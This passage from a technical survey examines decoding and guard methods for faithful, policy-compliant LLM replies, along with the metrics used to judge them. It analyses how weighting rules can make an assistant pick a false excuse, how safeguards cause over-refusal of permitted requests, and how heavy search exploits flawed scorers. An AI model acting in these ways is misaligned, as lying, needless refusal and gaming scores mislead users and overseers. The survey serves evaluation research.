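Their decoding method, faithfulness-oriented decoding (FOD), generates text greedily until a sentence scores below a threshold, then discards that sentence and goes back to the one before. It then samples several candidates for the next sentence at a time, drops any that score below a second threshold, and continues from those that keep the average score highest. Wu and colleagues report that FOD improved faithfulness by 12% over greedy decoding and by 19% over CAD across six sets of long-form tasks, including summaries and biographies.

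They also describe FOD as guaranteeing a minimum level of faithfulness for each sentence, but the guarantee applies only to the monitor's score, and the monitor makes mistakes. If none of the sampled sentences passes, FOD stops and returns what it has, so a visitor could get half an answer or none at all. FOD would also help less in conversation, where many replies are only a sentence or two long and checking each sentence is almost the same as checking the finished reply.

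*Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026), a more elaborate version of this approach, checks single tokens and longer segments. It rewrites the weak parts of a segment up to three times and returns "cannot answer" if the result still scores badly. On seven sets of questions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 score from 28.3 to 51.0, while the best of the other methods reached 34.7. F1 measures the words an answer shares with the reference answer and penalises extra ones, so some of this gain may come from shorter answers rather than more faithful ones.

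Token-Guard's check on single tokens is also a weak test of support. A token's score is 0.6 times the similarity between the model's internal features for the token and for the text so far, plus 0.4 times the token's probability. A token needs a score of 0.4 to pass, so a similarity of 0.7 is enough even if the probability is zero. The score compares "10" or "9" with the notice only through the language model's own probabilities. The checks on segments compare the text with the input, but again through the model's internal features.

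*Monitoring Decoding* (2025) uses a second model to find doubtful tokens in a partial reply and a small tree search to replace them. It aims at factual correctness, not faithfulness.

*Selective Regenerative Decoding* (Pu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) saves the good beginning of a flawed draft. The method generates several drafts, ranks them with a reward model, keeps the best and discards the worst. It cuts each of the drafts in between at the first point where the reward drops and writes a new ending. On mathematics problems, it was nearly as accurate as best-of-N selection and generated far fewer tokens.

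Their results also show that scores on unfinished text are still unreliable. On difficult science questions, where the reward model was noisy, Llama-3.1-8B answered 23.7% correctly when the method checked for a drop at every position and 29.7% when it checked at every fifth or tenth. Accuracy fell back to 23.7% when it checked at every hundredth, presumably because errors had spread by then. On mathematics, where the reward model was more reliable, the interval made little difference. Pu and colleagues warn that rewriting gives a reward model's biases more influence than choosing among finished drafts, because the system keeps producing new text to suit those biases.

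No test of these newer methods measured faithfulness in conversation, so the KCTS results on Flan-T5-XL remain the closest evidence for this use of search. Better classifiers may come from work on detecting hallucinated tokens. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task as scoring every output token from 0 to 1 and evaluates detectors against token-by-token annotations. Such a detector takes the completed text as input, so it can't simply replace RIPA during decoding, but it could label the model's own replies, which RIPA could then train on instead of synthetic data.

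## Keeping replies within a written policy

A reply can be faithful to its source and still break one of the operator's rules. Suppose a customer of an online shop writes, "I sent my headphones back three weeks ago. Why haven't I had my refund? Please pay it into my PayPal account." The source is the shop's order record, which shows that the customer paid £60 by card, that the headphones arrived, and that the refund is on hold until Friday while the fraud team reviews the account. The shop's policy has six rules.

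| Rule | What a decoder has to check |
|---|---|
| Never use the word "guarantee". | the words of the reply |
| Include the sentence "Refunds arrive within 10 working days." | the words of the reply |
| Don't promise a refund that the shop hasn't approved. | the meaning of the reply, and the order record |
| Don't reveal fraud reviews. | the meaning of the reply |
| Confirm the customer's identity before discussing an order. | the conversation so far |
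| Pay refunds only to the original payment method. | the proposed payment, and the order record |

A program can check the two wording rules exactly. To ban "guarantee", the decoder masks any token that would complete the word. To require the sentence about working days, it masks the token that ends the reply until the sentence has appeared. *Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents* (2023) describes a softer method, NeuroLogic decoding, which is a form of beam search that penalises partial replies for breaking rules about required and forbidden words. Methods with lookahead generate several more tokens after each candidate to estimate whether the finished reply will meet the requirements. In the experiments for *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (2024), lookahead needed 8.6 to 15.4 times as much computation as greedy decoding.

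The rules on promises and fraud reviews concern what a reply means. "The money will be with you tomorrow" is a promise, but no single word marks it as one, so the system needs a trained scorer. Ready-made moderation models are a poor substitute. Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) observe in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* that such tools mostly cover general safety and miss the details of an organisation's own policy.

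No decoder can check the last two rules from the reply alone. Whether "I've refunded £60 to your PayPal account" complies depends on what the customer has confirmed and how they paid. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study cases in which the assistant can't see the facts that decide compliance. If the order record left out the payment method, even a perfect reader of the conversation would miss a violation.

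### When the policy forbids the true answer

Suppose the customer has confirmed their identity, the system has four candidate replies, and the faithfulness score penalises only unsupported statements. A refusal would then get the maximum score.

| Candidate | Faithfulness | Relevance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: "Our fraud team is reviewing your account." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Excuse: "We're short of staff, so refunds are slow this month." | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
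| Partial answer: "Your refund is on hold until Friday. I can't discuss the reason." | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Refusal: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the partial answer scores highest at 0.87, ahead of the disclosure and the refusal at 0.67. Some other weights favor worse replies. The disclosure beats the partial answer whenever the weight on compliance is less than 40% of the weight on relevance. The excuse, which is a lie, beats the partial answer whenever the weight on faithfulness is less than 30% of the weight on relevance. For example, weights of 0.1 on faithfulness, 0.5 on relevance and 0.4 on compliance select the excuse.

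A system that maximises relevance subject to a compliance score of at least 0.5 also rejects the disclosure and returns the false excuse. To return the partial answer, it also needs a faithfulness threshold. An operator who adds a policy check to a system that rewards helpful replies may therefore make the replies less truthful.

The simplest strict rule is to refuse whenever the full answer breaks the policy. This avoids both leaks and lies, but the customer doesn't learn that the refund is on hold until Friday, even though the policy allows the assistant to say so.

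Leaving out the fraud review isn't unfaithful, so the rule against revealing it conflicts only with relevance. The rule requiring a sentence about working days does conflict with faithfulness, though it looks harmless. This customer has already waited three weeks, so the required sentence is false, and a decoder that enforces the rule perfectly will include it in every reply. No weight or threshold can reconcile the two criteria here, so the shop has to change the rule, for example by applying it only to refunds it has just approved.

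### InferenceGuard: a safety budget for each reply

LARA's threshold, described in the section on minimum levels, applies only to the average over many replies. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit for each reply. Its method, InferenceGuard, treats generation as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices with a limit on their total cost. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each choice is the next token. The task cost, which is the negative of a helpfulness reward, is added when the reply ends. Any token can add a safety cost, and the total safety cost must not exceed a budget $d$.

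InferenceGuard adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. If the token at step $t$ has safety cost $c_t$, then

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

Ji and colleagues set the discount $\gamma$ to 0.999, so later costs count slightly less. Dividing by $\gamma$ keeps the remaining budget on the same scale as the next cost. Once $z_t$ reaches zero, a very large penalty replaces the task cost.

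Ignoring the discount, suppose the shop has a cost model for its policy and a budget of 10. The model assigns a cost of 1 to "Your refund is on hold", which leaves 9. Continuing with "while our team reviews" adds 4 and leaves 5, and "your account for fraud" adds 7 and leaves −2. The reply is now over budget, so it receives the penalty however helpful it is. Under a fixed multiplier, a high enough helpfulness score could have offset the cost.

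The remaining budget shows what a reply has spent so far, but not what it will spend later. InferenceGuard can therefore use a critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters that reads the language model's internal state and the remaining budget. It predicts whether the budget will last to the end of the reply and what the final task cost will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five sampled replies to each training prompt. The search then proceeds in blocks:

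1. Sample 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. Give the penalty to any continuation that has used up the budget or that the critic expects to do so. Rank the others by task cost.
3. If every continuation has the penalty, sample again, and block each token from the position where a failed continuation used it.
4. Keep the best quarter and extend them by another block.

### What "almost surely safe" depends on

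Ji and colleagues prove that if the optimal way of generating replies has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one, which is what "almost surely" means. The proof makes the penalty infinite. If an overspending reply had any chance of appearing, the expected cost would then be infinite too. For this to protect a customer, four further conditions must hold:

1. The cost model has to recognise every violation. "Safe" means only that the costs it assigns stay within the budget. A harm model that charges nothing for "The money will be with you tomorrow" would count that promise as safe.
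2. Costs must never be negative. Ji and colleagues assume this so that a reply can't recover once it has overspent. But several of the average costs they report are below zero, including −1.01 and −2.94 for InferenceGuard itself. With such a model, a reply could spend 12 on a forbidden promise, earn back 5 with a polite ending and finish within a budget of 10.
3. The system has to find the optimal way of generating replies. InferenceGuard compares a limited number of samples, relies on a critic that can be wrong, and uses a large finite penalty in place of an infinite one.
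4. The search has to find a reply within the budget, because InferenceGuard has no fallback. If the second round of sampling also fails, the algorithm carries on with the failed continuations and returns the best of them.

The experiments used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, and two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca, which has no safety training, and Beaver-v3, which does. "Safe" is the share of replies whose total cost stayed within a budget of 10. The two versions of beam search also compared 128 candidates. ARGS scores one token at a time and is guided here only by the cost model.

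| Method | Alpaca reward | Alpaca safe | Beaver reward | Beaver safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 6.15 | 29.5% | 5.83 | 75.9% |
| Beam search with a fixed multiplier | 6.58 | 50.2% | 8.63 | 87.4% |
| Beam search with a budget | 8.29 | 58.9% | 10.31 | 97.4% |
| ARGS with the cost model | 0.19 | 81.6% | 0.01 | 98.4% |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 7.08 | 88.1% | 10.26 | 99.7% |
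| InferenceGuard with the critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 10.27 | 100% |

On Alpaca, 9% of InferenceGuard's replies still exceeded the budget, so the theorem doesn't describe what the program does. On Beaver, 100% stayed within it, which is a good test result but doesn't guarantee the same for the next prompt. The same reward and cost models were used to train the critic, guide the search and grade the replies, so a bad reply that the cost model failed to penalize would have counted as a success at every stage.

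Tracking the budget explains only part of the gain. On Alpaca, replacing the multiplier with a budget raised beam search by about 9 points. InferenceGuard without the critic added another 29, apparently because it samples again and avoids the tokens that failed. Adding the critic gained 3 more. The time per reply rose from 1.1 seconds to 71 on Alpaca and from 1.2 to 39 on Beaver.

Nobody appears to have tested InferenceGuard on a company's policy. The shop would need a cost model trained on its own rules, and the model's input would have to include the order record, which shows which promises the shop had approved.

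### Tests of policy adherence in customer service

The best-known tests are τ-bench, from 2024, and its successor τ²-bench. A language model plays a customer with a goal, and the assistant has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. Scoring depends largely on whether the database ends in the right state. Some tasks require changing a record, and in others the customer wants something the policy forbids.

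Most attempts to improve these scores do not change decoding. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) converts the policy into a graph of steps. Before each reply, a second model identifies which steps the conversation has completed and gives the assistant instructions for what to do next. With GPT 5.4 in both roles, the share of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 0.42 to 0.62, averaged over airline, retail and telecom tasks. *Beyond IVR* (2026) also attributes its gains to structured orchestration, with which GPT-4o-mini outperformed the more capable GPT-4o.

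One decoding method has results on τ-bench, but it applies only to actions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which constrains tool calls, the structured commands that look up an order or issue a refund. A developer writes the policy as logical conditions, such as "before any order lookup, an identity check must have succeeded for the owner of that order". Agent-C then checks each call in three steps:

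1. The model writes the tool's name and arguments under a grammar.
2. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, compares the call with the earlier calls and with facts from the database.
3. If the call breaks a condition, Agent-C deletes it and the model writes another. After a fixed number of failures, an error message goes into the prompt instead.

In the refund dialogue, a call to send the money to the PayPal account would fail step 2 because the order record shows a card. The model could then propose the card, but that payment should also be blocked if the developer has written a condition for the fraud review.

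With Qwen3-32B on τ-bench's retail tasks, Agent-C raised the share of conversations that followed the rules from 37.7% to 100%. The share in which the assistant also completed the task rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. On airline tasks, completion rose from 17.3% to 35.8%. AgentSpec, which rejects forbidden calls without constraining decoding, had a higher airline completion rate of 38.7% but followed the rules in only 79.3% of conversations.

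Constrained decoding contributes less to these results than the solver does. Kamath and colleagues also tested a version of Agent-C that prompts the model again after a forbidden call, as it must with closed models that don't reveal their token probabilities. With Qwen3-8B, both versions followed the rules every time. The version with constrained decoding completed 42.1% of retail tasks and 39.3% of airline tasks, compared with 36.5% and 36.7% for the version that prompts again.

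The 100% figure applies to the policy as the developer has formalised it. For rules that require the customer's consent, the researchers added a tool that records it, but the solver checks only that record, not what the customer wrote. Agent-C also returns ordinary text without checking its content, so the assistant could follow every rule about refund payments and still tell the customer about the fraud review.

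Formalising the policy may also be harder than this test suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into conditions that worked as well as the handwritten ones, but that policy was already a tidy document. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build a whole customer-service assistant from a business's records and a client's requirements. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, built assistants that passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for an expert's version.

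### Rules that are easy alone and hard together

What an assistant may tell a customer often depends on several rules at once. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 47.6% of 1,000 cases from working chatbots involved more than one policy, and that errors were about three times as common in these cases as in the others. They then wrote policies for 30 invented companies, along with 900 customer requests that each involved at least two rules. For each request, they listed what the reply must contain and what it must avoid. A reply fails if it misses anything on the first list or includes anything on the second.

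Nine recent models failed on 33.1% of the requests on average. The best, GPT-5.5, failed on 15.9%. Five of the models also answered requests that tested each rule separately, with error rates of only 2.4% to 4.2%. If mistakes on separate rules were independent, an error rate of 4.2% per rule would produce failures on about 12% of requests with three rules. The actual failure rates for these five models ranged from 15.9% to 49.3%, so combining the rules causes additional errors.

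Most failing replies either gave away what they should have withheld or withheld what they should have given, but not both. In the refund dialogue, the disclosure is the first kind of failure and the refusal is the second. GPT-5.5 failed 13.1% of the time on requests of this type, where the reply must reveal some details and protect others. Rules that require a step first, such as an identity check, were the hardest type for seven of the nine models.

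Another language model judged the replies, and Liu and colleagues selected requests likely to expose failures, so these are not error rates for everyday traffic. Still, this benchmark comes closest to combining the criteria that a decoding method would have to handle. The models tested had the policy in their prompts and used no special decoding. Kang and colleagues mention one earlier system, FLAP, that enforces workflows through constrained decoding. The main gap in the evidence is that there appears to be no published test of whether a decoding method can keep the *wording* of customer-service replies within a company's policy.

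### The cost of refusing too often

An assistant can break few rules by refusing everything, and ARGS came close to being this unhelpful in the InferenceGuard experiments. With the cost model, its replies were mostly safe but had rewards near zero. Ji and colleagues explain that most were very short, which kept their scores from the cost model low. One of their sample replies, to a question about the law on counterfeit goods, breaks off in the middle of a meaningless sentence.

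Tests on τ²-bench's airline tasks show the same drawback in customer service. Kang and colleagues ran each task four times with GPT 5.4, alone and with three safeguards. ToolGuard uses fixed code to block forbidden tool calls. PolicyGuard is a verifier that reads the dialogue and explains what the assistant should do instead. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) introduced it in *PolicyGuard*, before PolicyGuide.

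| Safeguard | Correct when the request was forbidden | Correct when the change was permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% |

ToolGuard handled forbidden requests correctly in ten more runs but completed permitted changes in 23 fewer. This trade would benefit only an airline that considered one violation at least 2.3 times as bad as one failure to help. On the stricter measure, which counts only tasks completed in all four runs, the rate for permitted changes stayed at 19.2%, so the lost completions were in tasks that the assistant had been completing only some of the time.

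PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide did better than ToolGuard on both kinds of request, so compliance does not require over-refusal. Both systems identify the missing step for the assistant. A decoder that only masks or rejects does not provide this information, although Agent-C partly compensates by letting the model try another call.

A single score can hide over-refusal. In the airline tasks, 24 of the 50 requests are forbidden, so an assistant that never changed a booking could score up to 48%. In the retail tasks, where 7 of 114 are forbidden, the same behaviour would score at most 6%. For this reason, Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, propose reporting compliance as a profile, with a separate index for tendencies such as over-refusal.

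The measurement also depends on how strictly the test's designers read the policy. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) audits the behaviour that such tests label as correct, using a judge that allows an action only if the policy states it or a required procedure implies it. By that standard, telling the customer that the refund is on hold until Friday would be a violation unless the shop's policy provides for it, and the bare refusal might be better. If the shop wants its assistant to give the partial answer, its policy has to state what the assistant may tell customers as well as what it must withhold.

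## How far the measured gains in faithfulness can be trusted

In the dialogue experiments, people rated only small samples of the replies. Most of the reported gains in faithfulness were measured by programs that score replies automatically, so the gains are only as reliable as those programs. A reply that scores higher can also be useless to the person asking, for instance if it copies the source.

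### How a program scores faithfulness

The simplest measures count shared words. Suppose the source sentence is "The museum opens at 10 on Sunday". Word overlap is usually summarised by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the reply's words that occur in the source, with recall $R$, the share of the source's words that occur in the reply:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The false reply "The museum opens at 9 on Sunday" shares six of its seven words with the source and scores 0.86, while the correct reply "Doors open at ten" shares only "at" and scores 0.18.

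Q2 generates questions from the reply and compares the reply's answers with the document's. It detects the wrong hour but does not take the conversation into account. Nandwani and colleagues give the example of a reply that correctly calls a film a comedy but refers to the film only as "it". Q2 generated a question about what "it" was called, got "comedy" from the reply and *Home Alone* from the document, and marked the reply as unfaithful.

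Dziri and colleagues trained an entailment classifier, FaithCritic, on 34,000 labelled replies from their work on FaithDial. The 14,000 unfaithful examples were original replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. The 20,000 faithful ones were either original replies that the source supported or replies that workers had edited.

PMI-Faith applies PMI-Decode's ratio to the finished reply, using a separate language model, the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM. Unlike Q2, PMI-Faith takes the conversation into account.

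The newest approach is to give a language model written instructions and have it act as a judge. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) splits a reply into claims and computes

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

One judge's instructions allow support from general knowledge as well as from the supplied context, so a true statement that the source doesn't contain could pass. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) uses a judge prompt for FaithDial that rules out new facts from the model's own knowledge. But the prompt accepts small talk without factual content as faithful, which FaithDial's definition does not, and it counts broken or repetitive text as hallucination. Two judges that follow their instructions correctly can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same replies.

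### Testing the measures against people

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced BEGIN, a benchmark for testing how well such measures work. It contains about 12,000 replies from four systems based on small models such as GPT-2 and T5. The researchers trained each system on three collections: Wizard of Wikipedia, TopicalChat and CMU-DoG, a set of conversations about films. Three annotators labelled every reply as fully supported by the source, not fully supported, or generic. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

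Nandwani and colleagues used BEGIN to compare PMI-Faith with older measures. They chose a cut-off for each measure on separate data and counted a reply as faithful if it scored above the cut-off. Precision is the share of replies above the cut-off that people had labelled fully supported, and recall is the share of fully supported replies that scored above the cut-off.

| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, Wizard of Wikipedia | F1, CMU-DoG | F1, TopicalChat |
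|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.401 | 0.785 | 0.531 | – | – | – |
| FaithCritic | 0.684 | 0.492 | 0.573 | 0.794 | 0.156 | 0.039 |
| Q2 | 0.517 | 0.744 | 0.610 | 0.705 | 0.543 | 0.487 |
| PMI-Faith | 0.607 | 0.818 | 0.697 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.584 |

PMI-Faith did best overall, but 39% of the replies it accepted were not fully supported, compared with 48% for Q2. Calling every reply faithful would give an F1 of 0.378, because people labelled only 23.3% of the replies fully supported. PMI-Faith's F1 fell to 0.643 without the conversation, so part of its lead comes from using that context. PMI-Faith's designers ran this comparison, but people outside their project produced the labels.

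FaithCritic was the best measure on Wizard of Wikipedia, which supplied its training data, but it was nearly useless on TopicalChat. Results that depend on FaithCritic are therefore weak evidence about other kinds of conversation.

All the measures in the original BEGIN study gave higher scores to replies that reused the source's wording. On average, unsupported replies that copied long stretches scored higher than supported replies that paraphrased. Scores also became less informative as sources grew longer. Sources average 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat, and in the last two, supported and unsupported replies received nearly identical scores. Much of the dialogue evidence for decoding methods comes from FaithDial and Wizard of Wikipedia, where the sources are short and the measures work best.

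A measure can also fail when the style of the replies changes. Dziri and colleagues trained several versions of T5 and compared FaithCritic's scores with those three human raters gave to 200 replies from each version.

| Training of T5 | Unfaithful according to FaithCritic | Hallucinated according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, with control tokens | 45.2% | 44.2% |
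| FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| FaithDial, trained to tell faithful from hallucinated replies | 1.4% | 19.9% |

FaithCritic was roughly right about the models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia but missed most of the hallucinations from those trained on FaithDial. One likely reason is that its faithful training examples included FaithDial's edited replies, while its unfaithful ones were unedited, so it may partly be detecting the editors' style. Human raters confirmed that training on FaithDial reduced hallucinations, but by 58% rather than the 91% that FaithCritic's scores imply.

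### Newer detectors and judges

Recent detectors check claims one at a time and take the earlier conversation into account. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list every claim in a turn, including those the turn presupposes. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields one claim about embroidery and one about the speaker. The model then checks each claim against the source and against claims accepted in earlier turns. It sorts the claims it can't verify into opinions, contradictions, claims without evidence, and admissions of ignorance. In tests with eight language models, this method detected hallucinations better than asking the model for a single verdict.

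In task-oriented dialogue, a detector can check a reply against a database. The method in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) builds its database during each conversation and had the highest F1 of the methods compared. Building the database beforehand from all of MultiWOZ gave worse results, because facts from other conversations made the check too strict.

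An F1 score for a hallucination detector means little without the share of hallucinated replies in the test. In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into conversations about Korean finance and tested whether language models could detect them. Llama-3.1-8B caught 95.8% of the hallucinated replies, but only 52.0% of the replies it flagged were hallucinated. Its F1 was 0.674, barely above the 0.667 it would have scored by flagging every reply, because half of the test replies were hallucinated. Qwen3-8B had a lower F1 of 0.655 but judged 72.0% of replies correctly, against 53.7% for Llama. All the models, including the strongest, were weakest at recognising when a refusal was justified.

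Model judges agree with people reasonably well. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to evaluate its decoding method. The judge's agreement with two human experts, corrected for chance, was 84% of the experts' agreement with each other. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a judge found 95.7% of the hallucinations that people had identified in 200 answers, but about a quarter of those it flagged were not hallucinations. Neither test used dialogue, and the second deliberately included many answers on which the judge and a word-overlap measure disagreed.

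When a judge is used to compare two decoding methods, whether its errors favour one method matters more than its average agreement with people. The comparison may still be fair if the judge makes the same mistakes on both methods' replies, but a judge that scores one method's style higher can reverse the result. In the multi-turn conversations of *MTRAG* (2025), two measures designed for faithfulness correlated well with human ratings of faithfulness. A judge that rated general quality favoured machine-written text, and its scores correlated very little with which replies people preferred.

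Human labels are uncertain too. Lewis and colleagues had three annotators relabel 227 turns from BEGIN, FaithDial and two other collections claim by claim, and the new labels differed from the originals in 26.4% of turns. The new annotators found content that the source didn't verify in 52 turns that the original annotators had accepted. Unsupported or contradicted claims appeared in 34 of these, and opinions or expressions of uncertainty in the other 18. The sample included extra conversations with contradictions and refusals, so these are not error rates for the whole collections. Still, a gain of a few points can be smaller than the disagreement over what counts as faithful.

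Agreement between people also varies with the task. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), three annotators labelled real exchanges between people and chatbots and reached a kappa of 0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *DialFork* (2026), which tests whether assistants follow procedures, one measure of agreement between annotators had a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.86. It is hard to validate a judge against labels this uncertain. *FaithLens* (2025) notes that annotators often agree poorly, and that even detectors built for general use perform unevenly across tasks.

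### Methods graded on their own objective

PMI-Decode searches for replies with high PMI-Faith scores, so its replies will tend to score higher on that metric whether or not they are better. The gain is even harder to trust because Nandwani and colleagues chose the method's settings partly by PMI-Faith scores on development data.

As safeguards, they used a separate model for PMI-Faith, also reported Q2, and had people rate the replies. The rise in Q2 eases much of the worry because Q2 works by a different principle. Some worry remains because Q2 also gives higher scores to replies that reuse the source's words, and contrast encourages that reuse. The human ratings don't depend on any formula, but the gains of 8 and 11 points correspond to only about four and six replies out of the 50 from each collection.

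The published scores for KCTS, the tree search that uses a classifier to judge unfinished replies, show how its results would have looked without an independent measure. The table compares the average score from KCTS's own classifier with the UniEval and human scores reported above.

| Replies | KCTS's own classifier | UniEval groundedness | Human groundedness (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided Flan-T5-XL | 88.75 | 75.70 | 1.95 |
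| FUDGE | 94.54 | 83.53 | 2.19 |
| KCTS | 98.30 | 91.78 | 2.37 |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | 97.90 | 95.16 | not rated |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 95.82 | 96.15 | 2.62 |

KCTS scores higher on its own classifier for faithfulness than both the fine-tuned model and ChatGPT. It scores lower than both on UniEval, and human raters put it below ChatGPT. It scores higher than FUDGE and the unguided model on all three measures, so that part of the result looks sound.

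Two authors rated these replies, and Choi and colleagues added a postgraduate student from the same institution as a third rater "for a broader and more objective perspective". The raters agreed closely on groundedness (alpha = 0.77), so the student's ratings can't have differed much from the authors'. But this agreement is less reassuring than ratings from a panel with no stake in the result would be.

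### Copying and saying little

Quoting the notice in full is an easy way to be faithful, but it may be of little help to a visitor who asked a specific question. Choi and colleagues guarded against this with a copy rate. If $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the reply into the source, the rate is

$$1 - \frac{d}{\max(\text{length of reply},\ \text{length of source})}$$

A copying rate of 70% or more has been suggested as a sign that a reply may be less useful. KCTS averaged 51.9%, up from 37.1% for the unguided model. But a reply that copies the whole source sentence and then adds equally long small talk has a rate of only 50%, so an average below 70% doesn't rule out widespread copying.

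Human judgements of copying partly fill this gap. As reported above, among replies that raters agreed were not copies, those from KCTS were still more faithful than those from the unguided model. But the raters' agreement on copying was low (alpha = 0.31), so this comparison leaves out many doubtful cases.

In FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues used two measures that separate copying from ordinary reuse of words. Coverage is the percentage of the reply's words that occur in the source, and density is the average length of the copied stretches. They found that the edited replies had about the same coverage as the originals but much lower density, because the editors had kept the source's vocabulary and rebuilt the sentences. A decoding method that raised faithfulness without raising density would be more convincing than one with a moderate copy rate.

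Saying less can also raise a faithfulness score. Under the formula from *HalluScan*, a reply with nine supported claims and one unsupported one scores 0.9. Deleting everything except one supported claim raises the score to 1, even if the user needed the other eight. The assistant that answered "Looks like it" when a user asked about events in March would also score 1, provided there was an event that month.

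BEGIN puts generic replies in a separate class, and Nandwani and colleagues counted these as failures. This stops a method from scoring well by giving empty replies, but it also penalises an honest "I don't know" when the source has no answer. Cho and colleagues therefore distinguish false refusals, where the passages contain the answer, from true ones, where they don't. This is the better test for a system that must sometimes decline, although their results show that automatic detectors are poor at telling the two apart.

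Another safeguard is to combine faithfulness with usefulness in the final score. A competition on conversations with retrieved documents, described in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), ranked systems by the harmonic mean of several measures of quality and faithfulness. If a system scores 1 for faithfulness and 0.2 for quality, its ordinary average is 0.6 but its harmonic mean is 0.33, so a system can't easily win by copying the documents or saying nothing. This works only if the quality measures give low scores when the answer is missing.

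### When the right source is supplied

In many of the dialogue experiments, the model received the correct passage. Choi and colleagues did this deliberately, to test the decoding method apart from retrieval, and they suggest using retrieved passages for a more realistic test. Supplying the correct passage is reasonable for comparing decoders, but it leaves out retrieval errors, a common cause of wrong answers. If a search returns a museum's Saturday hours for a question about Sunday, a reply that repeats them can be wrong and still receive a perfect faithfulness score.

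Models still make many errors in conversations where they have to find their own sources. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about law, medicine, research and programming over several turns, and required them to cite a source for each factual statement. Their judge retrieved the cited documents and checked whether they supported the text. The best configuration they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated in about 30% of cases. Some of these errors were about what a cited document contained, and a faithful decoder should reduce errors of that kind. The researchers chose hard questions and didn't test any of the decoding methods, so the size of that reduction is unknown.

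Retrieval also makes faithfulness harder to measure. In *K-FinHallu*, each turn comes with ten passages of up to 1,000 tokens, while a reply in Wizard of Wikipedia is based on a sentence or two. The older measures were already failing on texts of a few hundred words.

### When searching harder makes replies worse

Every automatic score is an imperfect substitute for quality. Searching moderately for high-scoring replies usually helps, because good replies tend to score well. A more thorough search is more likely to find the rare replies that score well only because the scorer is mistaken. The score then keeps rising while quality stops improving and eventually falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

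Suppose 40% of the museum assistant's replies are good and get a faithfulness score of 0.8, while 59% are wrong and get 0.3. The remaining 1% are jumbles of words from the notice, which the scorer mistakenly rates 0.95. Best-of-$N$ selection returns a good reply if the $N$ candidates include no jumble and at least one good reply, which happens with probability $0.99^N - 0.59^N$.

| Replies compared | Average score of the chosen reply | Chosen reply is good | Chosen reply is a jumble |
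|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 40% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 84% | 4% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 91% | 8% |
| 16 | 0.82 | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.87 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 0.94 | 8% | 92% |

Someone who saw only the scores would choose 256 replies, even though eight would serve visitors far better. MuCoCo's early searches failed in a similar way, producing text that met the constraints but was disfluent.

The PMI-Decode experiments on FaithDial provide a measured curve, where the pressure comes from $\alpha$, the weight on the contrast, and $p$, which limits the candidates to the more probable tokens. The table lists some of the PMI-Faith scores reported above alongside ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a reply matches the wording of the human reference.

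| α | PMI-Faith, p = 0.9 | ROUGE-L, p = 0.9 | PMI-Faith, no cut | ROUGE-L, no cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

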